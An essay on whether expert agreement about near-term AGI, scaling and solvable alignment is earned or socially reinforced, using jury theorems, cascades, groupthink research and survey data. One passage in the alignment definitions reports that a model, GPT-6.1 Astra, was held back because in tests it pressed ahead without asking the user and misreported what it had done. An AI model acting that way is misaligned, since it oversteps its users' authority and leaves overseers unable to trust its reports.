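# Near-term AGI, scaling and alignment: expert consensus or groupthink?

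## Which beliefs are in question, and who is said to share them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Commentators often attribute three beliefs about it to "the AI community": that AGI is near, that current methods will reach it with more scale, and that making such systems safe is a technical problem people can solve. Some take the agreement as a sign that informed people examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion. Others call it groupthink, meaning that members of a close-knit group have persuaded each other and stopped listening to doubts. The difference matters because a hundred experts who copied a view from the same three people provide about as much evidence for it as those three alone, and less than a hundred who each worked it out themselves.

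### What the words mean

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but few people noticed. A group of researchers reinvented it a few years later as a book title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Huxiu lists three alternatives to that definition. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind on its profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic on how far it speeds up research.

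Whether AGI is still in the future depends on these differences. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither offered a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra had just set a record on the newest ARC-AGI test, but the foundation behind the test said on launch day that it was not claiming AGI. In October, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, still put AGI two to three years away.

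Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) offers a sensible explanation of the disagreement: people who say AI has reached human level usually mean that it does well-defined tasks under supervision, and people who deny it usually mean that nobody can yet trust it to work unsupervised. Astra shows how wide that gap is. Huxiu reports that the model can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the standard is 80%. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a narrower definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a computer user can do, and still says only that AI has "almost" met it.

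Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a Harvard audience that as data, electricity and chips are added, new abilities appear one after another, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. These methods make up the current paradigm, which has three stages. Developers first train a large neural network on vast amounts of data. They then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Last, they let the model use more computation while it answers, so that it can work through a problem at length. "Scaling" once meant mainly enlarging the first stage but now covers all three, which makes the claim that scaling works harder to refute.

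Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Failures can be mundane. Infobae reports that OpenAI held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026 because in tests it sometimes pressed ahead without asking the user and did not always report accurately what it had done. The larger worry is the same fault in a system more capable than the people checking it. Tractability means how far further effort is likely to get in the time available, so a problem can have a solution and still be intractable before a deadline.

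With those terms, the three beliefs can take a form that someone could deny:

1. AGI will more likely than not exist within about five years. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date, usually summarised by the year to which that person gives a 50% chance. Anyone whose 50% year is 2040 rejects this belief, even if quite certain that AGI will come.
2. The current paradigm, with more computing power, more data and ordinary refinements, is enough to get there. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a new kind of method rejects this, however soon they expect the method.
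3. Technical work can make AGI-level systems reliably do what their developers intend, and can do it in time. Some people reject this because they think the problem has no solution, others because they think the solution will come too late.

The five-year cutoff is a choice, and a reader may prefer ten. More importantly, a person can hold one of these beliefs and reject another. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies that language models will lead to human-level AI, but he has said that human-level AI might take only several years or a decade.

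### Five groups under one name

The term "the AI community" groups together people with different knowledge and different reasons to speak. Many published AI researchers work on robotics, vision or theory and have no special insight into the largest models. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train those models, do have that insight, but they have also chosen to spend their careers building the technology. They are not a single bloc either; American Affairs describes sharply different internal cultures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

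The public hears mainly from lab executives. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reproduces remarks from 2025 in which Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, Hassabis put human-like systems three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put "powerful AI" two to three years away. All three lead organisations that need enormous sums of money. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, argued in October 2025 that fundraising had pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he also gave a figure of five to ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the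 three to five he gave the same year. The forecasts may still be right, but all this makes an executive's public number a poor guide to what the executive believes.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and writers who work on risks from advanced AI. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they debate on a few online forums. Some also work at frontier labs, so the groups overlap. Professional forecasters are the least connected to the field, and they know less about AI and have less at stake in it than the other groups. The best known are superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

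### The San Francisco consensus

Schmidt has made the best-known claim that agreement exists. At a technology policy conference in Washington in April 2025, he described a "San Francisco consensus" that AGI would arrive within three to five years and would then extend its own abilities without human input, according to RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026). He explained the idea more fully in an essay for a volume on the economics of AI that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) launched that December. He wrote that most of those leading AI development agree on at least three premises: ever-larger models can continue to drive rapid progress; the timeline is much shorter than people previously thought, with many now expecting superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) within two to five years; and the technology will bring unprecedented benefits.

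The premises in Schmidt's essay do not include the belief that alignment is solvable. The third premise is about benefits, and a person can expect enormous benefits if alignment succeeds while giving it only an even chance of success. Schmidt opens the essay by saying that experts are divided over whether AI threatens human survival, and in Washington he spoke of getting through "the eye of the needle" without killing everybody. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, says that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. Infobae reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for getting a superintelligence to share its makers' values. Whether the belief in solvable alignment is widely shared is therefore an open question that Schmidt's essay cannot settle.

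Schmidt's evidence that others share the first two beliefs is limited to the people he knows. "Everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway," he told an audience in March 2026 (The Singju Post, *Moonshots 241*, 2026). In Paris in July 2025, he said that a group of people he works with had "all basically convinced themselves", but added that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true" (Sadki, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*).

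The content of the consensus also varies. The imminent event was AGI in Washington, the transformation of the entire world in Paris, superintelligence in the essay, and, at Harvard, AI that learns on its own. People could agree with one of these predictions and reject another.

Schmidt does not fully share the view he made famous either. In January 2026 he told reporters at Davos that AGI would take somewhat longer than the two or three years people in San Francisco expect, and that superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, according to El País' *Eric Schmidt* (2026). In *The San Francisco Consensus*, he concedes that some leading thinkers doubt language models can plausibly lead to AGI, that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace, and that China is less interested in AGI than in practical uses of AI.

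### The charge of groupthink

In April 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the AI safety community's main meeting places, predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that it would still not be imminent. Most of the reasons were about the technology: scores near zero on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, elementary errors about cause and time, and no visible effect on productivity. Another was about the people who kept predicting near-term AGI. They struck the writer as insular and closed to even gentle criticism, a subculture whose members repeated ever shorter timelines to each other, from ten years down to two. In the comments, the writer argued that a debate between three years and seven feels like vigorous disagreement, though nobody in it is questioning the premises. The writer also complained that outsiders such as LeCun were mocked instead of answered.

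The most useful answer came from a commenter who also doubts that today's kind of model will scale to AGI, and who had recently argued the point with a couple of dozen safety researchers at a conference. Nearly all of them wanted to hear the case, and most had substantive counterarguments ready. A group that shuts out dissent would be unlikely to respond this way. However, a number of newcomers seemed never to have encountered the idea before, and the critic cited this as proof of insularity. The commenter also noticed that researchers would say there was a 10% or 20% chance that AGI will come from some quite different paradigm, and then think and talk as if there were no such chance. This observation does not fully support either side.

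Other commenters objected that the charge ignored actual work. They cited *AI 2027*, a scenario of AGI's arrival whose long research supplements go well beyond repeating a number heard from others. The critic replied that its model depends on the authors' intuitions about how long each step takes, and that someone with different intuitions could use the same model to get 2047 or 2177. One commenter called LeCun's arguments very weak and said that events had refuted them within months. If that is right, ignoring him is a judgement about quality, but an outsider will struggle to distinguish it from a group dismissing a critic to protect its shared views.

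A couple of dozen conversations and a general impression are thin evidence for either side. Later results have also weakened the technical half of the post. The AGI Society reports that by September 2026 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores do not settle the social half, because an insular group can still be right. Insularity affects how much its members' agreement adds to the arguments they give.

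### The opposite charge

Doubting AGI can also bring social rewards. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, complained that colleagues had turned from human-level AI to modest tools because they had made solid progress and did not want to risk their respectability. Santilli quotes the passage and notes that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two other founders, made similar complaints. On this account, academics avoided discussing AGI because it was not safe to do so, and their silence was therefore a poor guide to what the evidence supported.

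Later episodes fit the pattern. During an earlier lull in enthusiasm, The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* reported that researchers were mocking the term's proponents, and quoted the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane as saying she had never seen work on AGI worth taking seriously. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many academics still dismissed the labs' claims as marketing spin in March 2025. People who mock a view can still have good reasons for rejecting it, and the work Birhane had in mind may have deserved the mockery.

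Sceptics also repeat figures without checking them. In 2025 they often cited an MIT finding that 95% of companies running AI pilot projects got little or no return. The critic Gary Marcus cited it in the New York Times as a finding about AI pilots in general. Understanding AI checked the study and found that the figure applied to custom-built business tools, while pilots using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40% of the time.

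Academic pressure may also affect what researchers say about alignment. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, an online essay, alleges that universities and conferences reward solvable puzzles, so safety researchers who privately expect alignment to fail present themselves as making progress on a manageable part of it. The essay is one person's view and relies on assertion rather than evidence. If the allegation is true, fewer researchers hold the third belief than it appears.

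### Who relies on the answer

Governments have already acted on versions of these beliefs. Schmidt led the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on the blog Programmable Mutter, argues that no one has done more to shape recent American thinking on security. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* recalls that the investor Masayoshi Son promised President Trump AGI "within your term" at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but kept the old legal definition for now.

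Private investors in the US now put roughly as much money into AI in one year as the whole Apollo programme cost, about $180 billion in today's money, according to a comparison that Wladawsky-Berger cites. Sadki calls the belief in near-term AGI self-fulfilling because it attracts money and talent that may bring AGI nearer. However, investment doesn't guarantee that a method will work.

A student choosing a degree usually has to pick one forecast, while an investor can spread bets across several. Schmidt has urged universities to drop everything else and design a first-year course in using AI tools. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, argues that schools cannot wait for experts to agree on a definition of AGI, because a system can undermine the assumptions of schooling well before it meets anyone's standard.

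## How can earned agreement be told from socially reinforced agreement?

A student who can't judge the technical case for near-term AGI still has to decide how much weight to give the fact that many informed people accept it. That depends on how those people came to agree. Their agreement is earned if they weighed evidence that would probably have led them to a different conclusion if the view were false. It is socially reinforced if they would have agreed either way, because they followed one another, hid their doubts, or belong to a group that doubters rarely join. Most agreement is a mix of both.

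### Why agreement counts as evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the basic argument in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group tends to be close to 60%, which is a majority. If voters do worse than chance, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

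The assumption that voters err independently usually fails. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their errors can still be correlated, because the same evidence, concepts and training shape many votes. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, and each voter is then right 65% of the time. In the other 20% it misleads, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a million voters would not raise the 80%, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads.

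Nobody in this example copies anyone else or feels pressure to agree. A group whose members share evidence can lose most of the benefit of having many members, even if each one reasons honestly, so a lack of independence does not by itself show groupthink.

A larger group can also be less reliable than a smaller one when its members differ in skill. Adding a less competent member lets the majority overrule more individual mistakes but lowers the average competence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either effect can outweigh the other. A survey of thousands of AI researchers, many of whom have never worked on the largest models, is therefore not necessarily a better guide than a smaller sample of people who have.

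### How many opinions a crowd is worth

When the opinion is a number, such as the year in which AGI arrives, a short formula measures the loss. Suppose n people each give an estimate, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, averaging the estimates reduces the error variance to σ²/n. If ρ is positive, part of the error is common to everybody and averaging can't remove it. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance that m independent people would achieve, gives:

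m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of opinions. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985), working mainly with normally distributed errors, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller set of independent ones. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

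If the errors of 1,580 survey respondents have an average correlation (ρ) of 0.1, which most people would call weak, the respondents are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. If ρ is 0.01, they are equivalent to about 94. The effective number of independent respondents can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. When ρ is 0.1, the first 100 respondents are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the other 1,480 add less than one. These correlations are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how little we can learn from a headcount without knowing ρ.

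Ordinary survey statistics do not reveal shared error. Suppose each of the 1,580 forecasts has a typical error of ten years and the correlation between errors is again 0.1. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate from the spread of answers that the average is accurate to within about three months. The true figure is a little over three years. A shared error shifts all the answers together, so it does not affect their spread. For a given level of individual accuracy, a higher correlation makes the answers cluster more tightly. A narrow range of forecasts may therefore mean that the respondents know a lot or that they share a mistake.

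The formula assumes that everybody is equally accurate and equally correlated with everybody else, but real communities contain clusters, which makes outsiders valuable. With the correlation at 0.1, one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are independent of the group's adds a full opinion, while another 100 members of the group add less than a hundredth of one. An outsider will probably be less accurate, but even one with twice the typical error adds a quarter of an opinion, still far more than the 100 insiders. This is the strongest argument for listening to forecasters who know less about AI than the people who build it, though it fails if the outsiders get their views from the insiders.

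The correlation in the formula is between errors, which nobody can observe while a question is still open. We can estimate it by checking whether the same people were wrong in the same direction on earlier questions that are now settled, or by tracing where their opinions came from. Neither method gives a precise figure.

### How a cascade forms

Agreement can also lose its value as evidence when people sensibly learn from each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this happens. People decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right with some fixed probability. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not the signals behind those choices. At the start, the two options are equally likely to be correct, and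 anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the question is whether to accept that AGI is near, and each person's signal is right 60% of the time.

1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows the signal. Say this person accepts.
2. The second person can work out that the first had a favourable signal. If the second signal is also favourable, the second person accepts. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and a coin decides. Say the second person accepts as well.
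3. The third person sees two acceptances. The first is worth odds of 3 to 2 in favour. The second is worth less, because it may have come from the coin, and the combined odds are 12 to 7, or about 63%. If the third person's own signal is unfavourable, the odds fall to 8 to 7, which is still slightly in favour. The third person therefore accepts whatever the signal is.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have accepted in any case, so the third acceptance adds no information. The fourth is in exactly the third's position and accepts too, and so does everyone afterwards.

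This is an informational cascade. If the first two people had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have cancelled out, leaving the third person in the same position as the first. But the chance of avoiding a cascade falls quickly, to below 0.1% after ten people.

Suppose AGI is near. The first two people then start a correct cascade 48% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the process starts again. In the end the cascade is right about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for one person working alone and about 98% for a majority vote of 101 people who each report their own signal. A cascade of a million people therefore contains little more evidence than one person had. Even with signals that are right 80% of the time, the cascade is wrong about 14% of the time.

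Everyone in the model is rational, and nobody wants to conform or fears punishment for dissent. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast the resulting cascade with conformity that comes from sanctions or a taste for fitting in. Those forms are rigid and tend to become more robust the longer they last. A cascade is fragile because very little evidence supports it. In the example, anyone with evidence more than about 63% reliable has good reason to depart from the cascade. If someone publishes a single contrary signal no better than anybody else's, the next person relies on private evidence again.

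Sudden collective swings in opinion can be a sign of a cascade, but a group that weighs evidence properly will also change its mind together when the news is important enough. A cascade is more likely when the swing is out of proportion to the news, especially if most of the people who changed their minds had not examined that news.

The cascade model applies only when people see others' conclusions but not their reasons. When everyone can also see the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary ones eventually changes the group's conclusion. AI researchers publish data and arguments, so a pure cascade is unlikely among people who read them. But a forecast date spreads more easily than the reasoning behind it. A reader who worked through the research supplements to *AI 2027* had much more basis for judging its conclusion than someone who heard it from a friend.

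### Groupthink as Janis defined it

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how able advisers to American presidents had approved disasters such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close group can come to want unanimity more than they want to appraise the alternatives realistically, and he called this groupthink.

In Janis's full theory of groupthink, the main condition is a cohesive group. Groupthink is more likely if the group is insulated from outside advice, has a leader who promotes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical way of comparing options, or draws its members from similar backgrounds. Stress also raises the risk, particularly when members see little hope of improving on the leader's plan. Janis listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and do not question the morality of their cause. They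 explain away warnings and caricature their opponents. They censor their own doubts, take silence for unanimity and press dissenters to conform, and some appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information from the others.

Groupthink theory describes a committee or an inner circle and fits a whole research field badly. People who work on AI are scattered across rival companies, universities and countries, have no common leader and make no joint decision. The theory could apply to the senior staff of one frontier lab, a grant-making board, or a small circle of writers who read and fund each other. Someone who accuses the entire field of groupthink is usually using the word more loosely, and needs a different mechanism to explain how the conformity spreads.

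The evidence for the theory is mixed even for small groups. Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested it in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), using structured ratings of historical accounts of government decisions. Faults in the group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and external threat, which are central to Janis's account, did not. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that most support for the full model came from retrospective case studies of known failures. This is a serious weakness, because studying only failures can't show whether successful groups behaved the same way. James Esser's review *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) judged the theory more useful, but also found little consistent support for the role of cohesion. Robert Baron later argued in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that the symptoms are common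 in ordinary groups that do not meet Janis's conditions.

If Baron is right, a few symptoms of groupthink in the AI safety community, or among its critics, prove very little. Almost any group that cares about a subject will sometimes caricature its opponents. It is better to examine the group's procedures: whether leaders speak first, whether anyone is assigned to argue the other side, and whether outsiders review the work before the group commits itself. Friendship among colleagues, which outsiders tend to notice, has the weakest support of the proposed causes of groupthink.

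### Hidden doubts and missing doubters

A group can look unanimous even though many members disagree. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called one cause preference falsification, in which people publicly state views they do not hold because they would lose friends, income or standing by being honest. Since they have not changed their minds, their true views may come out suddenly.

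Suppose ten people privately doubt the official view. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up dissenting in public. If the second person were slightly more timid and waited for two others, only the first would speak. The group would then appear to have one dissenter and nine believers, even though all ten still privately doubted the view.

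Experts also sometimes hide their disagreements. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it presented a united position although they disagreed strongly about how much radiation was safe. Their reasons had nothing to do with whether the position was true. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the question, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

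The pressure to agree can run in either direction. Nilsson complained that early AI researchers hid their interest in human-level AI and turned to modest tools to protect their respectability. Today an employee of a frontier lab may hide doubts about a short timeline, and an academic in a sceptical department may hide a belief in one. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones can reveal the pressure, as can comparing what people say before and after they leave a job. Neither comparison is conclusive, since people who leave a company often have grievances, and a person may sincerely change their mind in the meantime.

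Pluralistic ignorance means that members of a group misjudge what the others believe. The usual example is a lecture that nobody has followed. The lecturer asks for questions, each student is too embarrassed to raise a hand, and each concludes from the silence that the rest understood. Preference falsification can cause this, but so can a vocal, unrepresentative minority. If a few people with very short timelines write most of the posts on a forum, readers may think the typical member agrees with them even though no one is lying. Researchers can test for pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and their estimate of their colleagues' views. If the estimates are wrong in a consistent direction, the perceived consensus differs from the real one.

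Selection effects can produce agreement without dishonesty or misunderstanding. Suppose 1,000 graduates are split evenly on whether AGI is near, and 20% of those who think it is take jobs related to it, compared with 5% of those who don't. The field then has 100 believers and 25 doubters, so 80% of its members think AGI is near, although nobody has persuaded anyone. If 40% of the believers but only 20% of the doubters then reply to a survey, 40 of the 45 respondents, or 89%, will say AGI is near.

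Such a figure is a poor guide to what people conclude from studying the question, since it reflects what they thought before they started. It is still some evidence, because the graduates who expected AGI may have known something the others did not. True beliefs also influence which field people choose, as when people who accept germ theory are more likely to become microbiologists. The best check is to compare people's views when they enter a field with their views some years later. If newcomers who doubted become convinced after working with the evidence, and few who were convinced become doubters, selection can't explain the change. A careful study would also have to find the doubters who left without saying why, since their absence would weaken the comparison.

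Selection affects sceptics too. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to spend years studying them, and may join a department of people who also chose not to study them.

### When following an expert adds evidence

An AI researcher can reasonably accept a trusted colleague's estimate, since nobody can work everything out alone. Philosophers disagree about how much the researcher's agreement then adds to the evidence for that estimate.

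In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word. Suppose one expert, X, accepts a claim and a second expert, Y, then agrees. Goldman argues that Y's agreement should raise an onlooker's confidence only if Y was more likely to agree with X if the claim is true than if it is false. For a blind follower both probabilities are 100%, so their ratio is 1 and the onlooker's odds stay the same. The odds also stay the same if Y copies X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right but 40% when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

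Y can achieve this by running a separate experiment, but also by listening to X's reasons, looking for objections that X never considered, and accepting the conclusion only after answering them. Goldman thinks an outsider can often presume some independence of this kind among scientists, because they habitually criticise each other. But when experts are split fairly evenly, the outsider usually knows too little about their reliability and independence to side with the larger camp.

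*When experts disagree* (Coady 2007) rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument as untrue in general, and gives a qualified defence of relying on how many experts hold each view. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a more specific objection, which *Belief Dependence* (Barnett) illustrates with cheating in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad would have copied anyone, his answer provides no evidence. But if he first made sure that Beth is good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is reliable. So deference can reflect a judgement about the source even when the person deferring has not looked at the problem.

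This is a fair point about the first person who defers, but it gets weaker as more people defer. If a thousand people trust the same forecaster because of the same famous prediction, the thousandth has checked nothing that the first did not. Their agreement would add much evidence only if they vetted the forecaster in different ways and some of them were ready to withdraw their trust.

Barnett proposes a more general test, which is whether someone could have predicted the agreement in advance. If learning one person's opinion lets an onlooker predict another's with certainty, the two opinions together are worth only as much as one. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by their strut and one person who judges it by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a bird is male and the one person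 says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. The millions are all competent and have not copied each other, but their agreement counts as only one opinion because they all used the same method.

The test suits the dispute over AGI because an outsider can apply it. If the forum someone reads or the department that employs them is enough to predict their timeline, their opinion adds little to those already heard from that forum or department. This applies to sceptics and believers alike. But predictability alone does not make a group irrational. Astronomers predictably say that the Earth orbits the Sun because the evidence is overwhelming.

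An expert who defers to other experts may be behaving sensibly and still make the group's testimony less useful. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, resolves this by separating what experts believe, taking everything into account, from what they endorse when they speak as experts. A doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest, even while privately giving that diagnosis some weight. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who report this way is a more reliable guide to the truth. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, disputes Dellsén's proof but supports the ideal of expert autonomy for a different reason: experts who decide for themselves, and experts with different perspectives, bring more kinds of criticism to a question and so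 make a mistaken consensus less likely.

A survey on AGI could use this distinction by asking each respondent for two arrival dates. The first would rest only on evidence and arguments the respondent has examined, and the second would also consider other people's views. If the first set of dates varied widely and the second clustered around a famous person's forecast, deference would be producing most of the agreement. The first answers would never be fully independent, because people can't forget everything they have heard.

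### Conditions for trusting a consensus

According to Miller, Aviezer Tucker argues that an outsider may infer from a consensus that the experts know something only if the consensus is uncoerced, large, and shared by people who have no other trait in common that could explain it. If the experts do not share an ideology, an interest or a patron, knowledge is the best remaining explanation for their agreement. Miriam Solomon objects that different biases can lead different people to the same conclusion by accident.

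The history of stomach ulcers supports Solomon. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. Miller gives several separate reasons why this error lasted. The rival theory, that bacteria caused ulcers, had supporters of low standing, and a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of it. Accepted physiology made it seem implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies also earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured the infection, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

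Tucker could answer that a long list of biases is very unlikely to produce complete agreement. Miller replies that no real consensus is complete. Most people would call agreement among 90 out of 100 people a consensus. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all of them will accept it less than 1% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time.

Miller therefore proposes three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

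The first is that the parties share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document that, on one analysis, succeeded because its key terms, such as "family planning", meant different things to different signatories. The San Francisco consensus has a similar weakness, since the event it predicts changes from one of Schmidt's accounts to the next. People who share standards can still disagree about some things. Physicists, for example, accept the mathematics of quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality.

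The second condition is that varied lines of evidence appear to converge, and that the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against its view. Barnett's chicken-sexers fail this condition. A belief that AGI is near would meet it better if trends in test scores, results from real workplaces and an understanding of how the models work each supported the belief separately than if every argument relied on extrapolating the same graph.

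The third condition is social diversity, which Miller defends with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and several kinds of studies support them. You then learn that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence still appears to converge, but the funding is now the best explanation of the agreement. Goldman cites a real comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

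Diversity in this sense includes sources of income as well as nationality, sex and discipline. Five competing frontier labs are diverse in some respects, but all five gain if investors believe AGI is near. Their agreement would be more impressive if it were shared by people who would lose money or status if the labs were right. Academic critics who compete with the labs for attention, or whose methods would become obsolete, also have something to lose if the labs succeed, so agreement among these critics should also count for less.

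A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct. Miller states that the failure removes only the extra support that the consensus itself provides. The members' reasons may be excellent, and an outsider who can follow those reasons should judge them directly.

An outsider who can't follow the experts' arguments can also check their track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence available. Few people can calculate when Santa Fe will next see a solar eclipse, but anyone there on the day can check an astronomer's prediction. AI forecasts can be checked the same way once their dates pass. Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, but the same forecasters have made many shorter-term predictions. A good record on those supports the longer forecast, though less strongly if the remaining steps to AGI differ in kind from the progress already predicted.

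### What to look for

People outside the field can look for signs of each mechanism, but most of these signs also have innocent explanations. For instance, someone may answer differently in private and in public because of a confidentiality agreement. Several signs together are much more persuasive than one. An investigator who checks only believers in near-term AGI, or only sceptics, will find faults only on that side.

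| Mechanism | Observable trace | What earned agreement would show in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sources or methods | Stated reasons lead back to a few works; past errors ran in the same direction | Different data and methods give similar answers; past errors fell on both sides |
| Informational cascade | People cite who holds the view more than why; opinion swings sharply on minor news | People can give reasons they have checked; opinion moves in proportion to the news |
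| Groupthink | Leaders announce a preferred answer first; members press doubters to conform; nobody seeks outside review | Members raise objections before deciding; outsiders review the work; doubters keep their standing |
| Preference falsification | Anonymous answers differ from signed ones; people change their stated view once the cost of honesty falls | Answers stay much the same whoever is listening |
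| Pluralistic ignorance | Members' guesses about their colleagues' views are wrong in a consistent direction | Members' guesses roughly match what their colleagues report |
| Selection effects | Newcomers already hold the view; doubters stay out, leave or ignore surveys | Newcomers with mixed views converge after studying the evidence; leavers and non-respondents hold similar views |
| Uncritical deference | Affiliation predicts opinion; followers revise their estimates as soon as a trusted figure does | People sometimes reject a trusted figure's claims, and do so more often when the claims are false |
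| Aligned interests | Agreement is strongest among those who gain from the view | People who stand to lose from the view accept it too |

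## When do researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

Surveys disagree about when AGI will arrive, although people who say that experts expect it soon usually have a survey in mind. Even counting only answers given since late 2024, survey estimates of the year by which AGI, or something close to it, has a 50% chance of arriving range from 2032 to 2098. Some of that range comes from who answered and the definition of AGI, but a surprising amount comes from how the organisers phrased the question.

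### Published researchers have moved their dates forward

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. It writes to researchers who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals and asks when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and judge feasibility, not adoption. Each gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

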